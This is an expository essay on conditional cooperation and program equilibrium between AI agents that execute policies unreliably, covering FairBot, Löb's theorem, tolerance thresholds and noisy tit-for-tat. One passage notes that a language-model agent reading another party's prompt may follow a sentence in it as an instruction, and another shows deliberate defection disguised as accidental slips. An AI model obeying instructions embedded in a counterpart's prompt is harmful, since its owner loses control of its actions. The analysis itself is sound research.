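# Conditional cooperation between AI agents that execute their policies unreliably

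## Conditional policies, commitments and the ways execution fails

In conditional cooperation, an agent does its part if the other side does the same, did so last time, or has signed something that obliges it to. Game theorists have studied such arrangements for decades because they offer a way out of situations in which each party does best by letting the other down. Most of the theory assumes that an agent does exactly what its policy prescribes, but real agents do not always do so. Agents that run on large language models, for example, carry out an instruction on some occasions and miss it on others. A bargain that holds between perfectly reliable parties can weaken or fail when the parties make such mistakes.

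The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Caspar Oesterheld, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a version in Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each player can either cooperate, which raises the other's payoff by 3, or defect, which raises its own by 1, and each cares only about its own payoff. Here b denotes the benefit that cooperating gives the other player and c the gain that defecting brings oneself, so b = 3 and c = 1. The four outcomes are as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

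| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own), and defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might earn 0. Yet two players who defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

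### Promises with a condition attached

Better communication does not help here, since both players already know everything about the game. They lack a way to bind themselves, and the outcome depends on what they commit to. If one player could commit to cooperate unconditionally, the other would choose between payoffs of 3 and 4, take 4, and leave the first player with nothing. If the first player instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other chooses between 3 and 1 and cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses this contrast to argue that conditional commitments are more powerful, though usually much harder to construct, probably because a party has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Its real-world example is a compact among US states, in which each state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner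 of the national popular vote if enough other states commit to the same.

A conditional policy is a rule that makes an agent's action depend on the other agent's policy, actions or commitments. The condition gives the other agent an incentive to cooperate. Suppose an agent's counterpart cooperates with probability p if the agent cooperates and q if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3p to the agent and defecting is worth 1 + 3q, so cooperating is the better choice only if p − q is greater than 1/3, or c/b in general. The difference p − q is the counterpart's responsiveness. It is 0 for an unconditional promise, however sincere, and 1 for a perfectly executed conditional one. Slips put it in between, and much of the question about unreliable agents is whether it stays above 1/3.

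When each side makes its action conditional on the other's, the two rules may allow more than one outcome or none. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday who each say "I go if you go". Both rules are satisfied if both people go, and also if both stay at home. If one wants to go only with the other, and the other wants to go only alone, no outcome satisfies both rules. The paper treats rules that do not determine a single outcome as a disagreement, which in its basic model gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. It makes an exception when one of the possible outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the rest, and under this exception two matching conditional promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma produce cooperation. The exception is a stipulation about how to read the promises, so some person or procedure still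 has to turn the pair of rules into a pair of actions.

### Programs that read each other

One such procedure is a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an action. One player's program can therefore condition on the text of the other's, which exists before either program runs, rather than on the other player's action, which depends on the first player's action.

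Howard got this setting from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with a numerical code for their own program written on their foreheads. The players no longer need to know that their opponents are rational, only which program they run. Just before the article went to print, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had independently established the same main result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Oesterheld roughly estimates that researchers have rediscovered the idea about three times. Moshe Tennenholtz named it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by switching to another program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these early authors all found the same equilibrium, in which both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. A player who submits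 something different meets defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

Tennenholtz also showed that, in any game, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by each picking an action or a set of probabilities over actions, provided that every player gets at least as much as it could still secure if all the others set out to punish it. This result is a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a family of similar results about repeated games, but it needs only a single round.

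In the proof, every player submits the same program text. It lists each player's part in the agreed play and, for each player, the punishment the others will impose if that player deviates. Each program compares the other submitted texts with its own. If they all match, it outputs its own player's part. If one player's text differs, it outputs the punishment for that player.

In the standard example the worst punishment is defection, against which a player can still get 1 by defecting too. So any reachable pair of payoffs that gives each side at least 1 can be sustained in a program equilibrium, including some lopsided ones. In Oesterheld's illustration, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time, so they get 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the alternative is 1, and by the same reasoning would accept a partner who cooperated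 only a third of the time. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible when players can read each other's code, but not which of the many possible bargains they will strike.

### How execution fails

All of this assumes that programs do what their authors intended. In a footnote, Tennenholtz stipulates that a program with invalid syntax gives its author a payoff worse than any outcome of the game and everyone else a payoff better than any, so nobody has a reason to submit one. This deals with programs that fail to run, but not with programs that run and do the wrong thing. Tennenholtz also notes that the computer running the programs may not be what carries out the chosen actions, so execution can also fail after a program has correctly chosen to cooperate.

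An agent's slip rate, e, is the probability that it executes a different action from the one its policy prescribes, and its reliability is 1 − e. Slips directly reduce payoffs only modestly. If two agents both mean to cooperate and each slips with probability e, each has an expected payoff of 3 − 2e, which at a slip rate of 5 percent is 2.9 instead of 3. The serious damage comes from how slips affect the conditions that sustain cooperation, and this damage can vary greatly between agents with the same slip rate.

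A flip turns an action into its opposite, and is equally likely whether the agent meant to cooperate or defect. A lapse always ends in defection, as when an agent times out or forgets to make a promised transfer. Suppose a perfectly reliable player faces a partner whose policy is to match the player's choice. If the partner is prone to flips, it cooperates with probability 1 − e after cooperation and e after defection, so its responsiveness is 1 − 2e, and cooperating with it is the better choice as long as e is below 1/3. If the partner is prone to lapses, the threat of punishment remains intact because it never rewards a defector by mistake. Its responsiveness is then 1 − e, and cooperating is the better choice as long as e is below 2/3.

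The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. If two players each submit a program that cooperates only with its exact copy, an error in the final action comes after both programs have run, so the other side still cooperates. At an error rate of 5 percent, the average payoff is the 2.9 worked out above. An error in the program text comes earlier and makes both programs defect, because they no longer match. If each text is wrong 5 percent of the time (and no two errors are alike), cooperation fails in 9.75 percent of cases and the average payoff drops to about 2.8, nearly twice the loss from action errors. A faulty text also stays faulty in every game its owner uses it for, while an error in the action may not happen again. Between these two stages, an agent with a correct text can misjudge whether the other side qualifies for cooperation. If it mistakes a cooperator for a defector,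 it loses the benefit of cooperating. The opposite mistake does no harm while everyone cooperates, but it raises the payoff from defecting.

Two agents may slip independently or together. Copies of one model with the same instructions may well slip in the same situations, and Oesterheld points out that encounters between copies, though odd for humans, are quite normal for computer programs. In the standard example, the average payoff is the same either way, but its distribution differs. With independent slips at 5 percent, exactly one side defects in 9.5 percent of rounds, and the other side gets nothing for its cooperation. If the slips always coincide, both defect in 5 percent of rounds and neither ever exploits the other. An agent that retaliates against one-sided defection would therefore have many occasions to retaliate when slips are independent, but none when they always coincide.

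An agent may know its partner's slip rate beforehand, learn afterwards that a particular defection was an accident, or see only that its partner defected. Even knowing the rate does not settle how the agent should respond. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear what an agent should do about a partner that cooperates 95 percent of the time, or how much punishment an extra 5 percent of defection deserves, and that this is one reason papers on program equilibrium have mostly not formalized the question. One way to formalize it is with a tolerance threshold, θ, the lowest probability of cooperation that an agent accepts from its partner as keeping the bargain. If θ is 1, a partner that slips 5 percent of the time never qualifies, even if it always intends to cooperate.

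A lower threshold also leaves room for strategic deviations, in which an agent deliberately departs from its stated policy because it gains by doing so. If its partner accepts 95 percent cooperation, a perfectly reliable agent can defect on purpose in one round out of twenty, earning 3.05 on average while its partner earns 2.85. An honest agent that slipped at the same rate against the same partner would earn the same, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from the record of play or the payoffs. A large enough penalty stops strategic deviations, but it can reduce slips only by giving the agent's owner a reason to pay for better reliability.

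### Selten's trembling hand

Game theory has a well-known model of players who make mistakes. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) introduced it to rule out equilibria that rest on unreasonable plans for situations that never arise, so it may not fully cover agents that execute their policies unreliably.

In a simple example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent then decides whether to start a price war. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters and the incumbent doesn't fight, the newcomer gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1. A war leaves both with 0. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, because the incumbent never has to carry out its threat. But if the newcomer sometimes enters by mistake, each mistaken entry starts a war that the incumbent would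 have done better to avoid. However small the probability of a mistake, the incumbent should therefore plan not to fight, and the newcomer, expecting that, should enter. Selten's perfect equilibria are those that remain as the probability of such mistakes shrinks to zero. He proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one.

The trembles are therefore a device for choosing among equilibria, and they have vanished by the time the payoffs are calculated. An agent that slips once in twenty actions keeps slipping at that rate, and we need to find out how much loss this causes. Selten also assumes that the players tremble independently, which rules out shared slips. An equilibrium passes the test if it withstands at least one pattern of vanishing mistakes, so passing does not ensure that it withstands the particular slips of a particular agent.

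The trembling-hand test is also a poor guide to what fallible people do. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) had volunteers play Selten's own three-player example for up to 230 periods. Groups that stayed together ended up at the trembling-hand outcome about 10 percent of the time and at the outcome the test rejects about 73 percent of the time. Groups that changed partners also favoured the rejected outcome, but by a smaller margin. The players were learning, and the fixed groups had a shared future to protect, so the result bears on how well the concept predicts behaviour, not on the losses that slips cause. An earlier experiment on the same game, reported in *Approximate truth of perfectness*, comes closer to the case of a fixed slip rate because every choice of every player had a constant minimum probability.

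### Prompts and programs

Oesterheld regards program games as a fairly literal model of what could happen when different parties deploy AI systems. A charity that lets software manage its donations could publish the source code, and other donors could make their own giving depend on it. For an agent that runs on a language model, the closest equivalent to a submitted program is its prompt, the written instructions its owner gives it in advance. A prompt can contain a condition such as "share the data if the other company's agent has instructions to share theirs", and the owner can show the prompt to the other side, whose agent can take it as input. To that extent, two companies that exchange prompts before their agents meet are playing a program game.

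The analogy between prompts and Tennenholtz's programs fails when agents make slips. The programs may randomize, but their text includes the probabilities, whereas a prompt doesn't include how often the model will do what it asks. That frequency depends on the model, its settings and the rest of the conversation, so the other agent can read the whole policy and still know nothing about its reliability. For the same reason, two identical prompts are equivalent to two identical programs only if the same model runs both, and an exact match between prompts is much weaker evidence of matching behaviour than an exact match between programs.

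Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file to read. A program that compares itself with its opponent treats the opponent's text only as a file. A language model takes in its own instructions and the other side's prompt as one stretch of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the other side's prompt only as text to read. It may follow a sentence in that prompt as an instruction, which can make the check fail in a way that Tennenholtz's programs do not.

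## Programs that check the other side's code

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can take the wrong final action, compare the two texts incorrectly, or contain an error in its own text. Such errors lower the payoff from keeping to the program and can also change what an owner would gain by defecting. The standard example is simple enough to calculate both effects.

If errors flip the final action, two owners who submit identical programs get 3 − 2e each, as calculated earlier. If one owner switches to constant defection, the other program also selects defection. Each action still flips to cooperation with probability e, so the switch pays 3e + (1 − e), or 1 + 2e. Keeping the original program is better for every e below 1/2. This limit is looser than the 1/3 calculated earlier for the perfectly reliable player, because a defector who slips loses part of the gain from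 defecting. If the owner could switch to a defector that never slips, the limit would be 2/5. If errors are lapses instead of flips, the equilibrium holds at any slip rate below 1, because a program that selects defection never cooperates by accident.

No retaliation follows a slip of this kind, even if the programs meet again, because the accident leaves both texts unchanged.

Now suppose that the program compares the texts only with probability q and otherwise cooperates. If both owners submit the same text, each still gets 3. An owner who switches to constant defection gains c = 1 for certain and loses b = 3 with probability q. The switch yields an average of 4 − 3q, so q must be at least 1/3 to deter it. Since q is the program's responsiveness, this is the c/b requirement again. The requirement is stricter when cooperation benefits the other player less. If cooperating gave the other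 player only 1.25, responsiveness would have to be at least 0.8, and a program that skipped one comparison in four would not deter defection.

The remaining case is an error in the program's text. If each text is altered with probability s, and no two alterations are the same, the copies match with probability (1 − s)² and both programs defect the rest of the time. Each owner's expected payoff is 1 + 2(1 − s)², which falls to about 2.3 at an error rate of 20 percent. Matches become less likely with more players, because Tennenholtz's version for many players requires every text to match. At a 5 percent error rate, ten texts all match only about 60 percent of the time.

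| Where the slip occurs | Payoff from keeping to the program | Payoff from constant defection | Keeping to it is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action flips with probability e | 3 − 2e | 1 + 2e | e < 1/2 |
| Comparison happens only with probability q | 3 | 4 − 3q | q > 1/3 |
| Text is wrong with probability s | 1 + 2(1 − s)² | 1 | s < 1 |

Errors in the text do the most harm to owners who keep to the program, but they never make defection attractive. Skipped comparisons do not harm these owners, so the omissions may go unnoticed until somebody exploits them.

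Two programs can fail to match even if neither author makes a mistake. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that an extra space is enough, as is one author writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" and the other writing the same rule in the reverse order. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to judge each one in advance. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could make this judgement itself.

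### Searching for a proof

The program FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch later renamed it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also encode statements about programs. If everything those axioms prove is true, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

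DUPOC also cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is much less obvious. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

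The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if the axioms prove the conditional statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", they also prove P. The axioms therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that are themselves provable, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two separately written DUPOCs as follows.

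1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The first program's code guarantees that if there is a proof of B, then A is true. The second program's code guarantees that if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true.
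4. The axioms prove the conditional in step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem they therefore prove "A and B". Each search finds its proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument still holds if the two programs' texts differ. The programs can be in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs from somewhat different axioms. The pair is also an equilibrium. DUPOC does not cooperate with a defector, so an owner who switches to another program cannot get the payoff of 4 and gets at most 3.

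A program's behavior depends on which action it has to justify. Exchanging the two actions throughout DUPOC gives CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. The argument from Löb's theorem still holds with the labels exchanged, so two CUPODs defect against each other. Critch had left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Exchanging the labels turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. If an unreliable agent's proof search breaks off early, the agent takes its default action, so DUPOC defects, which is a lapse, while CUPOD cooperates, possibly with a defector.

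A search through all possible proofs may never end, so DUPOC as described isn't yet a program one could run. Critch's paper therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, the programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. Two programs with different code and different limits also cooperate, provided that both limits exceed some threshold and each program allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is long.

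Even with a long search, a program can fail to recognise a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that uses its own proof search to check for one particular program and cooperates with all others. This opponent cooperates with DUPOC because its search fails. To recognise this, DUPOC must prove that the opponent's search fails, but that proof may be longer than the limit on either search. Whether it is too long is an open question, and if it is, DUPOC defects.

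Running the programs' searches would also take too much computation, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how the programs behave instead. They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. In their simulations with a library of eight programs, none of which makes slips, every population ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC made up part of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

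### Slips inside and outside the text

Whether a slip disturbs a proof-based program depends on where the slip occurs. Suppose first that it occurs outside the code. Two DUPOCs read each other's code, prove that both will choose to cooperate, and choose to cooperate. The machinery that executes each choice then fails with probability e, but the proofs remain correct because they were about the code. Each program earns 3 − 2e, the same as with exact copies, and the loss grows smoothly with e.

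The slip can instead be a line in the code that makes the program defect with probability e when it would otherwise cooperate. Oesterheld, in a note discussed below, treats a program with random choices as one that receives a long string of random digits as an extra input. "It cooperates" then means that it cooperates whatever the digits are. This is false for a program that slips on even one string in a million, and as Duclaux and colleagues note, a false statement has no proof of any length when the axioms prove only truths. The opponent's search for a proof therefore fails, and the opponent defects. The slipping program's own search then fails too, because its opponent does not cooperate. Both get 1, even if only one of them can slip. At a slip rate of one in a thousand, the payoff is 2.998 if the slip is outside the code and 1 if it is inside.

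The exact-copy program avoids this sudden drop in cooperation. If both texts contain the same line about defecting with probability e, they still match, and each program cooperates with probability 1 − e. Comparing texts can therefore fail when the wording varies, but it is unaffected by a chance of error written identically into both programs. Proof search copes better with varied wording but is more vulnerable to such errors.

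Randomness in a program's text prevents a proof of cooperation only when it can turn cooperation into defection. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If DUPOC cooperates with this program, the program cooperates with DUPOC whatever the random choice, so Löb's theorem applies and both cooperate.

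A second kind of proof-based program might tolerate slips if both players slip at the same time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduced CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Against a copy of itself the proof is trivial, because the two halves of the implication are the same statement. Independent slips make the implication false, since one copy can cooperate while the other slips. But if the copies use the same random digits, they slip together, and the implication stays true for every string of digits. They would then cooperate except when both slipped, though neither could prove that the other always cooperates.

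If the other side reads only a language-model agent's prompt, it sees a promise to cooperate but not the agent's slips in carrying it out. If it also analyses the model, it has to account for those slips and can't honestly conclude that the agent always cooperates. When the other side cooperates only if it is certain that the agent will, disclosing the model as well as the prompt can therefore end cooperation that disclosing the prompt alone would have allowed.

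Nobody is likely to prove theorems like these about a large language model soon. Barasz and colleagues called the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" in their set-up artificial, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that the proofs stand in for well-founded beliefs, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem still holds for those. Oesterheld agreed that this reading is more metaphorical, and that there is some distance between the mathematical model and how this would work in practice.

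### Accepting less than certainty

The obvious repair is to let each program cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least θ, the tolerance threshold. Suppose each program slips with probability e, and there is a proof that the second program meets the threshold. The first then tries to cooperate and succeeds with probability 1 − e, so it also meets the threshold if 1 − e is at least θ. The same holds with the programs swapped, and steps 3 and 4 of the earlier argument go through as before. Two programs with a threshold of 0.95 therefore cooperate at any slip rate up to 5 percent, but at 5.1 percent the argument fails and both always defect. Tolerance raises the highest slip rate at which the programs can cooperate from zero to 1 − θ, but cooperation still collapses abruptly above that limit, even if only one program exceeds it.

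A published example of a threshold concerns the opposite error, in which an agent cooperates when it should defect. Barasz and colleagues were dissatisfied with FairBot because it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could defect against them and lose nothing. They proposed PrudentBot, which searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second search must also assume that the axioms are consistent, because otherwise it cannot prove that a proof-searching opponent will ever fail to find a proof.

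Oesterheld's random program fails PrudentBot's second test, because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. The 2022 note therefore relaxes the test and requires only that the opponent defect against a constant defector with probability at least d. (Oesterheld writes this number as θ, but it is a minimum rate of punishment, whereas the tolerance threshold is a minimum rate of cooperation.) The random program defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot cooperates with it if d is at most 1 − ε. The note is inconsistent about the case where d equals 1 − ε. Cooperation fails according to one proposition, but succeeds according to that proposition's proof and the note's main theorem. It should succeed, since PrudentBot's definition requires a probability of "at least" d. If ε is 0.05, cooperation succeeds when d is 0.95 and fails when d is higher,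 in which case PrudentBot gets 1.15 and the random program gets 0.95.

PrudentBot's threshold sets a minimum on the other side's responsiveness, like q in the case of skipped comparisons. In the standard example, a responsiveness of 1/3 is enough to deter defection, so the note's main theorem allows ε to be as high as 2/3. A threshold of 0.99 is much higher than deterrence requires. PrudentBot's first test also still requires certainty, so a partner that lapses one time in a million fails it, however low d is.

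The main theorem covers DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the random program. Any two of them cooperate and form an equilibrium if d is at most 1 − ε. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them. Two owners can thus cooperate using quite different methods without agreeing on a program text beforehand, as long as neither method can turn cooperation into defection by chance.

### Belief in place of proof

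A more ambitious approach replaces proof with probable belief, but Löb's theorem then no longer holds. Suppose an agent counts as believing a statement when it gives the statement a probability above 0.9. If it believes both "a implies b" and a, it can only conclude that b has a probability above 0.8, because the two doubts can add up. The usual proof of Löb's theorem combines beliefs in this way, so the guaranteed probability falls as the proof proceeds.

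Payor's lemma is a related result with an easier proof. Call a group's belief that all its members will cooperate self-fulfilling if holding it would make them all cooperate. The lemma is that if a group can be shown to cooperate whenever it believes that this belief is self-fulfilling, then it cooperates. Abram Demski argued in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that the lemma still holds when beliefs are probabilistic.

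The proof starts from the trivial fact that if x is true, then "believing x would make x true" is also true. So anyone who gives x a probability above 0.9 must give this weaker statement at least as high a probability, and therefore believes that belief in x is self-fulfilling. By assumption, that leads the group to cooperate, so belief in x really is self-fulfilling. The agents can prove this, so they believe it, and by the same assumption they cooperate. Uncertainty doesn't accumulate along the way, because each step from one belief to another relies on a proved implication.

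*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) extended this to agents that require different degrees of confidence. They all cooperate if the evidence satisfies the most demanding agent. But these agents are uncertain only in their beliefs and always cooperate once their conditions are met, so the result doesn't cover execution errors.

A commenter on Kumar's post took that step by supposing that each agent cooperates only with some probability once its condition is met. If three agents each cooperate more than two thirds of the time, there is some chance that all three cooperate, even if no two ever fail at the same time. At 95 percent each, that chance is at least 85 percent. The agents can then apply the lemma to the weaker statement that everyone cooperates with at least this probability. Demski replied that the argument seems to work for "somewhat unreliable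 bots", but is less closely tied to what they actually do. The argument shows that the agents should expect cooperation if their probability estimates are any good.

These results are provisional. Demski was not sure that the axioms about probability are consistent once probabilities can refer to themselves, and later objected that Kumar's proof falsely assumes that a statement has probability 1 only if it is provable. Kumar has since added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stands by its core intuitions. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as "very fragile" and finds Payor's lemma more promising under uncertainty, but offers no decision procedure for the probabilistic case. A reference entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still introduces the probabilistic application with "If it works out". The calculation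 with the threshold θ is more secure because it uses ordinary proofs about probabilities, but it also requires a program simple enough to prove things about.

### Defecting up to the limit

Even when the logic works, tolerance leaves room for deliberate defection. A perfectly reliable opponent that defects just often enough to bring its cooperation rate down to the threshold θ gets 3 + (1 − θ), and the tolerant agent gets 3θ. With a threshold of 0.8, these payoffs are 3.2 and 2.4. Lowering the threshold reduces the tolerant agent's payoff by three times as much as it raises the opponent's.

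Accidental defections use up part of the defection that a partner's threshold allows, so the most reliable agents can defect on purpose the most. If an agent lapses 2 percent of the time and its partner's threshold is a 0.95 probability of cooperation, it can deliberately defect in about 3 percent of the cases where it would have cooperated. An owner who pays for better reliability can keep the whole benefit by having the agent defect more on purpose, unless the partner raises its threshold.

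A program called NicerBot shows the problem clearly. Scott Garrabrant describes it in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a post that replaces proofs with accurate predictions of what the opponent will do. NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its opponent's, by a fixed margin m, so two NicerBots push each other up to full cooperation. But Garrabrant notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With a margin of 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time already gets full cooperation in return, and gains nothing by cooperating more often. NicerBot's responsiveness is 1 up to that point and 0 beyond it. A program's response to a small reduction in cooperation must therefore exceed c/b, not just the difference between how it treats full cooperators and full defectors.

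The margin m protects against slips. If the predictions account for slips and the slip rate is no greater than m, two NicerBots still try to cooperate every time. With m = 0.05 and a slip rate of 10 percent, twice the margin, their cooperation rate falls to 45 percent. Garrabrant's alternative, ProbabilisticFairBot, cooperates exactly as often as it predicts the opponent will. No opponent can exploit it, but it has no protection against slips. If two such programs each slip even slightly, each sets its rate to match the other's reduced rate and then falls short of it, so the only rate at which both can settle is zero.

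Oesterheld left open how strongly an agent should react to a partner that defects a little more than it should, but told Filan that a reasonably harmless deviation should clearly leave both sides with a decent payoff. He added that which deviations count as harmless probably depends a lot on the game. A game theorist who came to see a poster on this work found it strange that the field had no formal concept of robustness.

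In the standard example, the responsiveness requirement sets a lower bound on punishment. An agent that defects 5 percentage points more often gains 0.05, so its partner must reduce its own cooperation by 0.05/3, or about 1.7 points, to cancel the gain. A larger reduction also deters defection, but it makes accidental lapses more damaging, because each side's punishment gives the other a further shortfall to punish. Suppose that each agent lapses with probability e and cooperates a further r points less for each point missing from the other's cooperation rate. Each agent's cooperation rate then settles e/(1 − r) short of full cooperation. With 5 percent lapses, the minimum deterrent of r = 1/3 produces a shortfall of 7.5 percent and a payoff of 2.85. Doubling r to 2/3 doubles the shortfall to 15 percent. If each agent tries to match the other's cooperation rate exactly, lapses bring r to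 0.95 and cooperation disappears.

A threshold of exactly 0.95 would do slightly better than the proportional rule at this slip rate, with a payoff of 2.9. But if the true slip rate were 6 percent, agents with the threshold would always defect and get 1, while agents with the minimum proportional response would still get 2.82. The threshold is better only for agents that know each other's reliability to within a narrow margin.

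## Repeated games in which a slip looks like a betrayal

Agents that cannot read each other's code can still cooperate conditionally if they meet repeatedly, because each can base its next action on what the other has done so far. A slip does more harm here than between programs that compare source code, because it becomes part of the history the partner responds to, and the partner usually cannot tell from that history whether it was an accident.

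### Tit-for-tat with slips

The best-known policy for repeated games is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s, in which programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. The Python library Axelrod, named after him, runs such tournaments, and the *Include noise* page of its documentation shows how flips affect two tit-for-tat players. In the table, C stands for cooperation, D stands for defection, and bold marks a flip.

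| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Player B | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

In round 5, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's cooperation. The two then take turns defecting, so each gets 4 and 0 alternately and averages 2 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. In round 8, B accidentally defects when it should have cooperated, and from then on both defect and get 1. If A had accidentally cooperated in round 8 instead, both would have gone back to cooperating. Once the players are taking turns defecting, another error is as likely to restore cooperation as to cause mutual defection.

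Suppose each player cooperates with probability x in some round. In the next round each intends to copy the other's last move but slips with probability e, so it cooperates with probability (1 − e)x + e(1 − x), or e + (1 − 2e)x. The only value of x that stays the same from round to round is 1/2, whatever the slip rate. A lower slip rate only slows the decline toward 1/2. With e = 0.01, the players cooperate 91 percent of the time in round 10, 68 percent in round 50 and 57 percent in round 100. In the long run they get 2 each, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, made the general point that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

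Lapses do even more harm than flips when tit-for-tat players meet repeatedly. They did less harm in the single-round games discussed earlier, because an agent prone to lapses never rewards a defector by mistake. But tit-for-tat players need that mistake to escape mutual defection. Karl Sigmund (2010) points out in *The Calculus of Selfishness* that if only cooperation can fail, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting in every round, and no further error can restore cooperation. Their cooperation rate in round n is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

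Harsher policies do no better. A player using the Grim policy cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round. If two such players each slip 1 percent of the time, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average and ends their cooperation.

### How much an agent can forgive

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and cooperates with probability g after the other has defected. If its partner cooperates at rate x, it intends to cooperate with probability x + (1 − x)g, and flips then alter some of these choices. Two players with the same g and e settle at the rate

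x = [e + (1 − 2e)g] / [g + 2e(1 − g)].

With g = 0, the formula gives tit-for-tat's cooperation rate of 1/2. With e = 0.01, forgiving only one defection in ten (g = 0.1) raises the rate to about 0.92. The same formula describes programs that simulate each other, with the grounding probability ε in place of g.

The formula is easier to interpret through the players' responsiveness, which is ρ = (1 − 2e)(1 − g) once slips are included. One defection raises the chance that the partner defects in the next round by ρ, which raises the chance of a counter-retaliation by ρ², and so on. Each slip therefore results in 1/(1 − ρ) defections, including itself, and cooperation falls short of 100 percent by e/(1 − ρ). At a slip rate of 1 percent, a slip results in 50 defections between tit-for-tat players and about 8.5 between players who forgive one time in ten. The programs described earlier, which punished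 each other in proportion to their shortfalls, had the same loss.

More generosity shortens these chains, but it also makes deliberate defection cheaper. A player who defects once more than it otherwise would gains c = 1 immediately. In the next round its partner is less likely to cooperate by ρ, which costs the player 3ρ. If the player is patient and cares about the next round as much as this one, defection does not pay as long as

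(1 − 2e)(1 − g) ≥ c/b.

This is the familiar requirement on responsiveness. The most forgiving policy that meets it has a responsiveness of exactly c/b, and the cooperation rate is then

x = 1 − e/(1 − c/b).

In the standard example, x is 1 − 1.5e. Each slip causes half a defection more than the slip itself.

| Slip rate | Highest generosity | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.985 | 2.97 |
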